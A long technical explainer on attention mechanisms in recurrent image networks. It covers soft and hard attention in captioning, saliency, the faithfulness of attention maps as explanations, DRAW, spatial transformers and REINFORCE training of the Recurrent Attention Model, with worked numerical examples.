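# Attention in recurrent networks that select image regions, and what it explains

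## What does it mean for a network to attend to part of an image?

In a neural network that processes images, attention is a computation that gives some parts of an image more influence than others on the network's next step. A recurrent attention network repeats this computation, and the favoured parts can change from one step to the next. Researchers have built such networks to classify pictures, write captions and track objects in video. Each step produces weights or coordinates that anyone can draw on the image, and the drawing seems to show which parts the network favoured. Whether it also shows the reason for the output depends on what the weights or coordinates represent and on what counts as a reason.

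### Encoders, hidden states and two ways of selecting

In a photograph of a busy street, a brown dog sits on the pavement among parked bicycles, shop signs, a few pedestrians and a bright orange telephone box.

An image encoder turns the photograph into numbers that the rest of the network can use. The encoder is usually a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole photograph. It lays a grid over the photograph and computes one vector per cell, a list of numbers describing what that cell contains. These vectors are called region features, or annotation vectors in captioning papers, and are written a₁ to a_L for a grid of L cells. A 4 × 4 grid has sixteen. Suppose the dog fills cells 10 and 11 and the telephone box fills cell 7.

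A recurrent network works in steps and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state summarises what the network has processed so far. At step t, the new state is h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h_{t−1} is the old state, x_t is the new input, and f is a learned function that stays the same at every step. A captioning network typically runs one step per word. By the time it has produced "a dog beside a", its hidden state has changed, so the same sixteen region features can lead to a different selection.

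Soft attention gives every region a positive attention weight αᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and passes on the weighted average z = Σ αᵢaᵢ, called the context vector. If cells 10 and 11 receive 0.5 and 0.3 and the other fourteen cells share the remaining 0.2, the context vector mostly represents the dog, with a small contribution from the rest of the image. Shading each cell by its weight produces an attention map, which is usually shown as a heat map over the photograph.

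Hard attention selects one region or a few and passes on only those. The selection can be a region feature from the grid, or it can be a glimpse, a small crop of the image around a chosen point, often sharp at the centre and coarser around it. The part of the network that chooses the next location from the hidden state is the fixation policy. The ordered list of locations is a scanpath: telephone box, dog's head, dog's paws. (The word also covers the sequence of places where a person's eyes rest.)

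Soft and hard attention need different training methods. Soft attention is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights. Hard attention jumps from one region to another, which gives no such gradient, so researchers commonly use REINFORCE, a rule that makes a sampled choice more likely when the reward that followed was higher than expected.

Soft and hard attention also differ in what they leave out. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) uses the psychological terms "divided" and "selective" attention for nearly the same contrast. Divided attention modulates every stimulus and completely inhibits none. Soft attention likewise keeps the telephone box in the context vector, at a weight of 0.01, whereas under hard attention with sharp crops, a pedestrian outside every glimpse cannot affect the answer. If the network selects among region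 features instead, the pedestrian may still affect the answer, because the encoder has already processed the whole photograph.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) describe a captioning network with a soft and a hard version. They interpret the attention weight αᵢ either as the probability that location i is the right place to focus or as the relative importance of that location in the blend of image features. Neither interpretation refers to the location's effect on the output.

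### Three things called saliency

Papers on attention often use the word "saliency", which can mean conspicuousness, usefulness for a task, or influence on an output. In the street photograph, different regions are salient in each sense.

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program for computing how conspicuous each point in a colour image is. The program is not given a task. It makes copies of the image at nine scales and subtracts coarse copies from fine ones, so a point scores highly when it differs from its surroundings. This produces six maps for brightness, twelve for colour (red against green and blue against yellow), and twenty-four for edges at four angles.

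Simply adding the forty-two maps could hide one odd object among general clutter. The program therefore rescales each map to a common range with maximum M, takes the average m of the map's other local peaks, and multiplies the map by (M − m)². If M is 10, a colour map with one strong peak on a telephone box and other peaks averaging 2 is multiplied by 64. An edge map crowded with spokes, railings and lettering, where the other peaks average 9, is multiplied by 1. The program then combines the maps into one saliency map and moves a circular focus to the highest point. It suppresses that point for a while, a step called inhibition of return, and moves to the next highest. In one of the paper's demonstration photographs, the focus went first to an orange telephone box.

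Itti and colleagues found that most of the locations their model selected in natural scenes were objects of interest, such as faces, flags and vehicles, though they conceded that there was no objective reference to score the selections against. The model also reproduced some results from human visual search. It selected a target with a unique colour or orientation immediately, however many distractors surrounded it, but took longer with each added distractor to find the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones. Standing out doesn't help a target if the model has no map for the feature that makes it unique. And because the computation doesn't take the task into account, the saliency map of the street is the same whether the viewer wants to know the breed of the dog or read the shop signs.

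A model that selects regions for a task values them by how much they help with that task. In *Learning where to Attend with Deep Architectures for Image Tracking*, Denil, Bazzani and colleagues (2011) describe their tracker as building a saliency map, in which a location's value is how well its features help the system localise the target, regardless of novelty. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) similarly object that the usual saliency detectors rely on mostly hardwired computations over low-level properties and ignore the demands of the task. A network that has learned to name animals should attend to a brown dog even if an orange box in the same image is brighter.

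The remaining sense covers maps that someone computes afterwards to find out which pixels influenced an output. *RISE* (2018) describes a method that randomly samples the input to produce a pixel importance map for a classifier, without access to the classifier's internals. Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describes this family of methods as summarising where networks "look" for evidence. "Look" is figurative here, because an ordinary convolutional classifier takes in the whole image at once and does not select a location.

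Confusing how conspicuous a region is with how much it influences the network has practical consequences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports a study in which people used heat maps to work out what a husky-or-wolf classifier was doing. The control group received bottom-up saliency maps of the kind Itti and colleagues compute, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people try harder. Those maps don't depend on the classifier, so they cannot explain it, and every real attribution method in the comparison did better.

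A map that does depend on the classifier may still explain little. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph are essentially the same. Such a map locates a region without showing its contribution, which is the amount by which it raises or lowers the score of a given output. The telephone box, for example, might raise the score of "street" and lower the score of "field". Attention weights don't show whether a region raises or lowers a score, and they aren't specific to one output. The network of Xu and colleagues computes one set of weights per step before it scores any word, so "dog" and "bicycle" share a map at that step.

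### Explanations that fit the model and explanations that convince

An attention map is a candidate for a built-in explanation, meaning one read from a quantity that the model computes and uses in making its prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction, such as computing gradients or masking parts of the image. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), is a post-hoc method that samples variations of one input and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* also lists attention among the designs that can produce explanations for their own predictions, and the only drawback it gives is that these designs tie the user to particular architectures.

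Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design, saying that their explanations are more faithful than any computed afterwards for a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which people had taken to be interpretable until later work cast doubt on it. This seems right. The attention weights do play some role in the computation, but a heat map of them need not describe that role correctly.

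The relevant property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what determined the model's output. It differs from plausibility, the degree to which the explanation looks right to people. Suppose a network labels the street photograph "dog" and a heat map highlights the dog's head. Almost anyone would find the map plausible. But if every dog in the training photographs sat on a pavement, and the network was responding to paving stones, the map would be unfaithful.

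Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier with this kind of defect. They trained it on twenty photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME maps. In their printed example, the map for a husky mislabelled as a wolf highlights the snow. The map is correct about how this classifier works, even though snow is an absurd basis for telling a wolf from a husky. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

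The experiment had a small sample and was not designed to separate faithfulness from plausibility, but it is useful here because its designers knew independently what the classifier relied on. The students' improvement alone would not have shown that the maps were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional counterexample with text, in which an explainer highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model made its decisions. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

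Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and range of inputs.

### From foveal glimpses to captions

The idea of feeding a network small patches in sequence is older than deep learning, but early systems often took the patch locations from a hand-tuned saliency map. In *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, Larochelle and Hinton (2010) described what they believed was the first working system to learn where to look jointly with recognition. Each glimpse copies pixels exactly near the chosen point and averages them over small hexagons further out. A Boltzmann machine, a network of binary units with a probability distribution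 over their states, accumulates the glimpses into one hidden layer. A separate controller scores every possible next position and is trained to predict the log-probability that the Boltzmann machine gives to the correct label after a glimpse there.

One of their tests used 15 × 15 pixel images with a short white bar somewhere near the edge, and the task was to say whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. A symbol in the centre indicated the bar's location but not its orientation. The system solved the task perfectly when its training also rewarded it for modelling the images. When it was trained on the labels alone, its error rate stayed at 50%, because it never learned features for the symbol and so could not find the bar. A region can therefore be necessary for finding the evidence without containing any of it, which complicates reading a scanpath as a list of reasons.

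Larochelle and Hinton's model classified photographs of faces into seven expressions with 62.7% accuracy using six glimpses, compared with 58.2% for a standard classifier that used the full images. But the glimpses were large, and three of them amounted to about 60% of the image. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model can combine views than that it can work from a small part of the image.

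Denil and colleagues applied the approach to video, using a policy learned during tracking to select the points that most reduced uncertainty about the target's position. Mnih and colleagues then built their model around a recurrent network and trained its fixation policy with REINFORCE. A year later, Xu and colleagues applied soft and hard attention to image captioning.

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most large models. They use self-attention to relate all parts of an input to one another, and they do not need to carry a hidden state from step to step. The shift to transformers is already visible in the history of the field given in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Researchers still worked on sequential glimpses in 2025 and 2026. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) trains a fixation policy alongside a recurrent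 spatial memory and lists four other glimpse models from those two years, some of them built on transformers.

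## How does a recurrent network weight all regions of an image?

The soft version of Xu and colleagues' captioning network uses only weighted averages and small neural networks, so we can trace the steps from the photograph to a single output word.

### From the photograph to the next word

The encoder is VGG, a convolutional classifier already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues kept its parameters fixed. They fed it a 224 × 224 pixel crop and took a convolutional layer's output, a 14 × 14 grid with 512 numbers per cell. That gives 196 region features, a₁ to a₁₉₆. Earlier captioning networks mostly used a single vector from the top of such a classifier, which can lose details that a richer caption needs. Each cell nominally covers 16 × 16 pixels, but its 512 numbers also depend on a wide area around it, and the areas of neighbouring cells overlap heavily.

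Before word t, the network gives every region a score,

e_ti = f_att(a_i, h_{t−1}),

where h_{t−1} is the hidden state left by the previous word and f_att is a small neural network that is the same for all regions. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, give the usual form of such a function as wᵀ act(W₁h + W₂a + b). Learned matrices transform the hidden state and the region feature, a nonlinear function such as tanh squashes their sum, and the learned vector w reduces the result to one number.

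A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

α_ti = exp(e_ti) / Σ_k exp(e_tk).

The weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. f_att therefore needs its nonlinearity. Without it, the hidden state would add the same amount to all 196 scores, and the weights would stay the same for every word of the caption.

A gate then scales the weighted average that forms the context vector:

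ẑ_t = β_t Σ_i α_ti a_i.

The gate β_t is a single number between 0 and 1, computed from h_{t−1}. The attention weights must sum to one even when the next word is "of" and the photograph is probably little help. At such a step, a small β_t can scale down the whole context vector. Xu and colleagues report that adding the gate made the attention weights emphasize objects more.

The recurrent part is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a memory vector c_t alongside the hidden state. Its inputs are the previous word, the previous hidden state and the context vector. From these it computes a candidate update g_t and three vectors of gates, and then

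c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t,
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f_t sets how much old memory survives, the input gate i_t how much of the update enters, and the output gate o_t how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

Finally the network gives each of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary a probability proportional to

exp(L_o(E y_{t−1} + L_h h_t + L_z ẑ_t)).

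Here y_{t−1} is the previous word, E turns it into a vector, and the three L matrices are learned. The context vector affects the word directly through L_z and indirectly through h_t, which also retains some information from the context vectors for earlier words.

The LSTM needs an initial memory state, c₀, and hidden state, h₀, before it can generate the first word. Xu and colleagues compute each by passing the unweighted average of all 196 region features through a separate small network. The LSTM therefore starts with some information about the whole image that did not pass through the attention weights.

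### Four regions and two words

Suppose the street photograph had only four regions, containing the dog, a bicycle, a shop sign and the telephone box. The network has produced "a" and is about to choose the next word. Its scores for the four regions are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

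Each region feature in this example has only two numbers, one for fur and one for wheels, to keep the context vector small. The feature is (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the bicycle, and (0, 0) for each of the other two regions. With the gate at 1, the context vector is (0.61, 0.22), and the network outputs "dog".

Two words later the caption reads "a dog beside a", and the new hidden state gives scores of 0, 2, 0 and 1. The weights become 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.22, and the context vector becomes (0.08, 0.61). A word like "bicycle" is now much more likely. The telephone box's weight rose from 0.08 to 0.22, but the box adds nothing to the context vector because its feature is (0, 0) in this toy example.

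During training, Xu and colleagues also add a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_i (1 − Σ_t α_ti)².

The penalty pushes the total weight that each region receives over the caption towards one. "Show, Attend and Tell" describes it as encouraging equal attention to every part of the image, and reports that it improved caption scores and made the captions richer. Almost every caption is too short to meet the target of one for all regions. Each word has a total weight of one to distribute, so a ten-word caption has ten units for 196 regions. For a fixed caption length, the penalty is smallest when every region receives the same total, which is about 0.05 for a ten-word caption.

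Over the two steps in the example above, the four regions' totals are 0.69, 0.83, 0.17 and 0.31, and the sum in the penalty is 1.30. Giving each region a total of 0.5 would reduce the sum to 1.00. The shop sign may therefore gain some weight because no other word has used it, whether or not it helps with the current word. The trained network's weights reflect both this preference for coverage and how useful each region is for each word, and the balance depends on the constant λ.

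### How training moves the weights

The training data consist of photographs with human-written captions, without labels showing which region matches each word. The main loss is the negative log-probability of the caption. Any tendency to give the dog's region more weight at the word "dog" has to come from that loss, through its effect on the scores.

Leave the gate at 1 and drop the index t. Raising one score raises that region's weight and lowers all the others. For the softmax, ∂α_j/∂e_i is α_i(1 − α_i) when j = i and −α_jα_i otherwise. Substituting this into ẑ = Σ_j α_j a_j gives

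∂ẑ/∂e_i = α_i a_i − α_i Σ_j α_j a_j = α_i(a_i − ẑ).

Raising the score of region i moves the context vector from its current position towards a_i, at a speed proportional to α_i. Now let u = ∂L/∂ẑ be the direction in which the context vector would have to move to increase the loss L fastest. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂e_i = α_i u·(a_i − ẑ) = α_i(b_i − b̄),

where b_i = u·a_i, and b̄ is the average of the b values weighted by α. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a score rises when adding more of that region's feature would lower the loss by more than the current average does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula for a transformer. It carries over because both networks take a softmax and then a weighted average. (In the captioning network, u also includes effects on later words, and the coverage penalty adds a gradient of its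 own.)

Suppose the weights are still 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 when the next word in the human caption is "bicycle". Suppose also that u = (1, −2), so fur in the context vector raises the loss and wheels lower it. Then b is 1 for the dog, −2 for the bicycle and 0 for the sign and the telephone box, and the weighted average is 0.16. The gradients with respect to the scores are 0.51, −0.49, −0.01 and −0.01. If each score could be changed independently, one gradient descent step of size 1 would change the weights to 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09.

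The sign and the telephone box both gained weight, although neither helps to predict "bicycle", because they were less harmful than the average. A region's score depends on how it compares with the other regions the network was blending at the time, so a modest weight does not necessarily mean that the region was useful.

The scores cannot change independently, because the gradient adjusts the parameters of f_att, which all regions and photographs share. From this caption, the network therefore learns to raise the score of bicycle-like features when the hidden state resembles this one. The factor α_i also makes the gradient very small for a region with a weight of 0.001, even if that region would have been the ideal choice, so the network is slow to correct a confident mistake.

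Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the weights and the vectors being averaged. A helpful vector gains weight, the larger weight gives it a larger share of the next update, and the update makes it more helpful still. In the transformers they analyse, a learned matrix produces these vectors from the input, so *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) locates the specialisation in that matrix. Only half of this loop can operate in the captioning network, because Xu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, which means the region features cannot change. Everything downstream of the context vector, such as L_z and the LSTM, can still adapt to the favoured regions.

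*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the score gradient has exactly the form of REINFORCE, the learning rule commonly used for hard attention, with the expected value as its baseline. Both raise the scores of choices that do better than average. However, REINFORCE uses the reward that followed from selecting one region, whereas b_i is a slope that estimates what would happen if the current blend contained slightly more of region i. A region could look helpful in small amounts and still lead to a bad prediction if the network used it alone.

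### Averaging features instead of predictions

If α_i is the probability that location i is the right place to focus, the proper prediction is an average of predictions, Σ_i α_i p(word | a_i). To compute it, the network would have to process each location separately. Over a whole caption, it would have to process every sequence of locations, because each choice of location changes the hidden state for all later words. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, put the number of sequences for five words and 196 regions at 196⁵, or about 289 billion. Soft attention instead averages the features first and makes one prediction from the result.

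Predicting a word from the weighted average of the image features gives nearly the same probabilities as averaging the predictions from each location. Xu and colleagues treat the hidden state as a linear function of the context vector followed by tanh. To a first-order approximation, averaging before such a function gives the same result as averaging after it. The word scores are linear in the hidden state and the context vector, so the averaged features give roughly the average of the scores that the individual locations would have given. Applying a softmax to the averaged scores gives a normalised weighted geometric mean, which multiplies each word's probabilities from all locations, each raised to the power of its location's weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to one across words. Xu and colleagues then rely on an earlier result by Baldi and Sadowski that this geometric mean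 is close to the ordinary one.

For example, two locations might each have a weight of 0.5 when the only choice is whether the word is "dog". One location alone would give "dog" a probability of 0.99, and the other, showing a blank wall, would give it 0.50. The ordinary average is 0.745, but the geometric version gives 0.91 because the confident location has a much larger score, which raises the average score. The approximation is therefore rather poor when one location is decisive and another is uninformative, which seems common in photographs.

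The step involving tanh is also weak, because the three gates of an LSTM depend on the context vector too and multiply the memory, which makes the real hidden state less linear than the argument requires. In a strongly nonlinear network, the average of two features may resemble something absent from the photograph. For example, averaging the features of a brown dog and an orange telephone box could, in principle, affect the rest of the network as an orange dog would.

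Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, bound the error by the maximum curvature of the prediction as a function of the weights. There is no error if the function is linear, or if all the weight falls on a single location, which leaves nothing to average.

They also measured how much the approximation worsens predictions, by training networks of identical size with either soft attention or the exact average of predictions. In German-to-English translation, the exact average reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct words, from 7.17 to 6.34. BLEU, which scores a text by the word sequences it shares with human reference texts, rose from 32.77 to 33.29. For questions about photographs, the evaluation score rose from 58.93 to 60.33. These gains are modest, so soft attention is a decent substitute on both tasks. However, neither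 task is captioning, and the photographs were divided into detected objects rather than grid cells. The translation weights were also more concentrated under the exact average, with an entropy of 0.82 against 1.24 for soft attention.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy offer an explanation for these diffuse weights. They built a task in which each example consists of five small images. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, which determines the label, and the other four show other things. One network scores the five images, and another classifies. With soft attention, the classifier was often confident and correct even though the relevant image had only a moderate weight. With the exact average, the predictions were confident and the weights were concentrated.

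To find out why, they fixed the weight on the relevant image and trained only the classifier. Under soft attention, the loss eventually fell to zero even at moderate weights, because the classifier learned to recognise a car in a blend of a car and four distractors. Under the exact average, the loss levelled off above zero for any weight below one, because some of the prediction always came from images that carry no information about the label. So with soft attention, the training signal to focus on the relevant image weakens as the classifier improves, and the weights improve quickly at first and then stall. The setting is artificial and has no recurrent network, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either. This gives a reason to expect that a caption network can name the dog correctly with much of its attention elsewhere.

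### Caption scores with and without attention

Xu and colleagues reported results that were state of the art at the time on three collections of captioned photographs. The table compares some of their scores with those of two captioning networks without attention. The log-bilinear model receives a single vector for the whole image at every word, and Google's network receives one only at the start. BLEU-4 and METEOR both measure similarity to human captions, and higher is better. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words.

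| Model | Flickr8k BLEU-4 | Flickr8k METEOR | COCO BLEU-4 | COCO METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-bilinear, no attention | 17.7 | 17.31 | 24.3 | 20.03 |
| Google's network, no attention | – | – | 24.6 | – |
| Soft attention | 19.5 | 18.93 | 24.3 | 23.90 |
| Hard attention | 21.3 | 20.30 | 25.0 | 23.04 |

On Flickr8k, the smallest collection, soft attention beat the log-bilinear model on both BLEU-4 and METEOR. On COCO, the largest, soft attention tied with the log-bilinear model on BLEU-4 and scored almost four points higher on METEOR. The result for Google's network comes from an ensemble of several models, tested on a different split of the data.

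These scores don't isolate the effect of attention, because the networks without it came from other research groups and differed in other ways, and the table has no row for the same captioning network with uniform weights. Xu and colleagues suggest that the METEOR gain on COCO may have come from their regularisation, which included the coverage penalty, and from their use of lower-level image features. The scores are good evidence that a network with attention could write competitive captions in 2015, but much weaker evidence of how much attention contributed.

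### Moving a window over the image

The cells in a grid of region features are fixed, so the network can change how much each cell counts, but it can't zoom in on a small shop sign or fit a frame around a large dog. Two designs from 2015 replace the grid with a window whose position and size are continuous numbers, and both can still learn by ordinary gradient descent.

Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015), in *DRAW*, lay a small square grid of N × N filters over the image. Each filter returns a weighted average of the pixels, with weights that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the filter's centre. Five numbers, computed from the hidden state, control the whole window: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, the stride δ between neighbouring filters, the width σ of the bell curves, and an overall intensity γ. The horizontal centre of filter i is

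μ_i = g_X + (i − N/2 − 0.5)δ,

where g_X is the centre of the window. With N = 12 on an image 100 pixels wide and the window in the middle, at g_X = 50.5, a stride of 1 puts the filters between pixels 45 and 56. A stride of 9 spreads the same twelve filters from pixel 1 to pixel 100. The output has 12 × 12 numbers either way, so a wide window is coarse and a narrow one can be sharp.

If F_X and F_Y hold the bell-curve weights for the columns and rows, the patch the network reads is γF_Y x F_Xᵀ, where x is the image. Every step is smooth, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the position and the stride. In principle every pixel also contributes, which is why de Santana Correia and Colombini class the mechanism as dividing attention over all pixels while in effect selecting a patch. But a bell curve is practically zero a few widths from its centre, so a narrow window in one corner gets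 almost no gradient from a digit in the opposite corner. Gregor and colleagues scaled the parameters so that an untrained network starts with a window over roughly the whole image, which should help.

Gregor and colleagues tested the reading mechanism on images of 100 × 100 pixels containing a handwritten digit among fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses of 12 × 12 values, the error rate was 3.36%. They compared this with the hard-attention model of Mnih and colleagues, which had an error rate of 8.11% with eight glimpses, even though it received patches at four zoom levels each time. Some of the improvement may come from the adjustable window rather than from smooth training.

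DRAW was mainly a system for generating images, and on that task the comparison between versions with and without attention is cleaner. At each step, one recurrent network reads a patch of the training image and of the remaining error, and another adds a patch to a canvas. Gregor and colleagues also ran a version without attention, which reads and writes the whole image at every step. On handwritten digits, the version with attention needed at most 80.97 nats (a unit of information) to encode an image on average, compared with 87.40 for the version without it. The version without attention began with a blurry digit and sharpened it all over, while the version with attention traced the strokes.

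The other design is the spatial transformer, which is unrelated to the transformers that later replaced recurrent networks. In *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015), a small localisation network takes the image, or a grid of features, and outputs the parameters of a geometric transformation. In the version meant for attention, these are a scale s and two shifts, t_x and t_y. Each point (x, y) in the output crop takes its value from the point (s·x + t_x, s·y + t_y) in the input, with coordinates running from −1 to 1 in both. If s = 0.5, t_x = 0.5 and t_y = 0, the crop covers the right half of the image's width and the middle half of its height. With six parameters instead of three, the module can also rotate and skew the crop.

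The source point usually falls between pixels, so the module interpolates between the nearest four. In one dimension, a source point at 3.2 gets 0.8 of pixel 3 and 0.2 of pixel 4. Moving the point slightly to the right changes the output in proportion to the difference between the two pixels, and this difference is the gradient that trains the localisation network. The gradient is very local, so it shows whether a small shift of the crop would help, but not that there is a dog on the other side of the picture.

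Jaderberg and colleagues used the module mostly in networks without recurrence. On loosely cropped photographs of house numbers, it reduced the error rate for the whole number from 5.6% to 3.9%. A recurrent model with hard attention had an error rate of 4.5%, averaging over several models. On a set of 200 bird species, four modules in parallel raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.1%. In a version with two, one learned to select the head and the other the body, although the only labels in the training data were species names.

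Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Spatial Transformer Networks*, let a recurrent network produce the transformation, so the crop could move from step to step. Their images contained three handwritten digits and clutter, and the network made one crop per digit. It misread 1.5% of the digits. A spatial transformer without recurrence, which had to fit all three digits into one crop, misread 2.0%, and an ordinary convolutional network misread 2.9%. The network zoomed in on single digits more readily when each crop had fewer pixels than the image, because a crop of the whole scene would then have been too coarse to read. Sønderby and colleagues also say that their attention trains faster than DRAW's, but they give no timings.

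Pixels outside a crop can still affect this model's answer, because the recurrent network uses convolutional features of the entire image to place each crop. For example, the position of one digit could influence where the network places the crop for another.

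## How does a recurrent network learn where to look next?

The Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) of Mnih and colleagues samples each location from a learned distribution, and REINFORCE adjusts that distribution according to whether the final answer was right. RAM therefore doesn't need the gradients used to move a smooth window across an image, which are mostly local.

### The parts of the Recurrent Attention Model

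RAM consists of a glimpse sensor, a glimpse network, a core network, a location network and a classifier.

The glimpse sensor receives the image and a location, given as coordinates from (−1, −1) in the top left corner to (1, 1) in the bottom right. It cuts out several square patches around that point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. For images of 60 × 60 pixels, Mnih and colleagues used three patches, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and reduced each to 12 × 12 numbers. A glimpse therefore holds 432 numbers, compared with the image's 3,600 pixels. Only the innermost patch is sharp, but the blurred outermost patch covers 64% of the image when the location is at the center.

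The glimpse network passes the 432 numbers from the patches through one layer and the two coordinates through another, then merges the results into one vector, g_t. The coordinates matter because the same short stroke can belong to a different digit depending on whether it lies at the top or the bottom.

The core network is the recurrent part. It updates the hidden state by

h_t = rect(W_h h_{t−1} + W_g g_t),

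where W_h and W_g are learned matrices and rect replaces negative entries with zero. The hidden state has 256 entries and is the model's only record of earlier glimpses.

The location network is the fixation policy. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get two coordinates. The model then samples the next location from a bell curve of fixed width centered on them. Mnih and colleagues also tried a fixed list of possible locations, but found it difficult to learn policies with more than 25 locations.

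After the last glimpse, the classifier computes a probability for each label from the final hidden state. It makes no predictions before then.

Suppose the image contains a handwritten 7 on the right, and the first, randomly placed glimpse lands on the left. The sharp patch is empty, but the coarsest one contains a grey smear on its right side. If training has gone well, the hidden state leads the location network to output a mean further to the right, and the next sharp patch contains part of the digit.

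### Learning from right and wrong answers

Ordinary gradient descent can train the classifier, the core network and the glimpse network, because a small change in their parameters usually produces a small change in the loss. The location network is different because it affects the loss only through the sampled locations. Suppose the model samples a location by adding random noise to the mean. Shifting the mean by 0.001 then shifts the location by 0.001, which is 0.03 pixels in an image 60 pixels wide. A sensor that copies whole pixels will almost always copy the same pixels after this shift, so the loss stays the same and its gradient with respect to the mean is zero. With a larger shift, the sensor copies different pixels and the loss jumps.

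Interpolating between pixels, as Jaderberg and colleagues do in the spatial transformer, would restore a local gradient. A network that instead samples one cell from a grid can't shift its location slightly, because it can only move from one whole cell to another, such as from cell 10 to cell 11.

REINFORCE avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of a choice instead of its consequences. Let R be the reward, which is 1 if the final label is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p(s) be the probability that the model samples the sequence of locations s. The expected reward for an image is J = Σ_s p(s)R(s), with an integral in place of the sum when locations are continuous. Because ∇p(s) = p(s)∇log p(s),

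∇J = Σ_s R(s)∇p(s) = Σ_s p(s)R(s)∇log p(s).

The last expression is an average over sequences, so running the model a few times gives an estimate of it. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its locations. For M sampled sequences, the estimate is

∇J ≈ (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t R_m ∇log π(l_t | h_t),

where l_t is the location drawn in that sequence from hidden state h_t, and π is the bell curve. The formula uses the value of the reward but not its derivative, so it doesn't matter that the loss jumps.

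With this version, every correct answer makes the sampled locations more likely, and a wrong answer has no effect. Mnih and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline b_t from the reward. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the location sampled at that step, because

Σ_l π(l) b_t ∇log π(l) = b_t ∇Σ_l π(l) = b_t ∇1 = 0.

The baseline learns to predict the reward from the hidden state by minimising the squared error. A sampled location then becomes more likely only if the reward was higher than the baseline predicted.

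For example, take one coordinate of one location. The location network outputs a mean μ of 0.2, the standard deviation σ is 0.2, and the model samples l = 0.5. Up to a constant, the log-probability is −(l − μ)²/(2σ²), and its gradient with respect to the mean is

(l − μ)/σ² = 0.3/0.04 = 7.5.

With a baseline of 0.6, a correct answer gives (1 − 0.6) × 7.5 = +3.0, and a wrong answer gives (0 − 0.6) × 7.5 = −4.5. If the update could change the mean directly, a learning rate of 0.01 would move it to 0.23 after a correct answer and to 0.155 after a wrong one. Instead, the update changes the weights of the location network. *Attentional Network for Visual Object Detection* (Hara, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for such a network, in which the gradient for the weights is the +3.0 or −4.5 times the input vector, here the hidden state. The mean therefore also shifts for other images that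 produce a similar hidden state.

The baseline reduces the noise in these updates. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time wherever it looks, and it samples locations 0.5 and −0.1 equally often. The log-probability gradients are then +7.5 and −7.5, and the updates average zero with or without the baseline. Their variance, however, falls from 33.75 without a baseline to 13.5 with a baseline of 0.6.

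The updates are still noisy. If looking at 0.5 leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the average update for that sample is +1.5, but one time in five it is −4.5. The same final reward also applies to every location in the sequence. If the model finds the digit with its third glimpse but misreads it, the update will usually make that useful location less likely, along with the rest.

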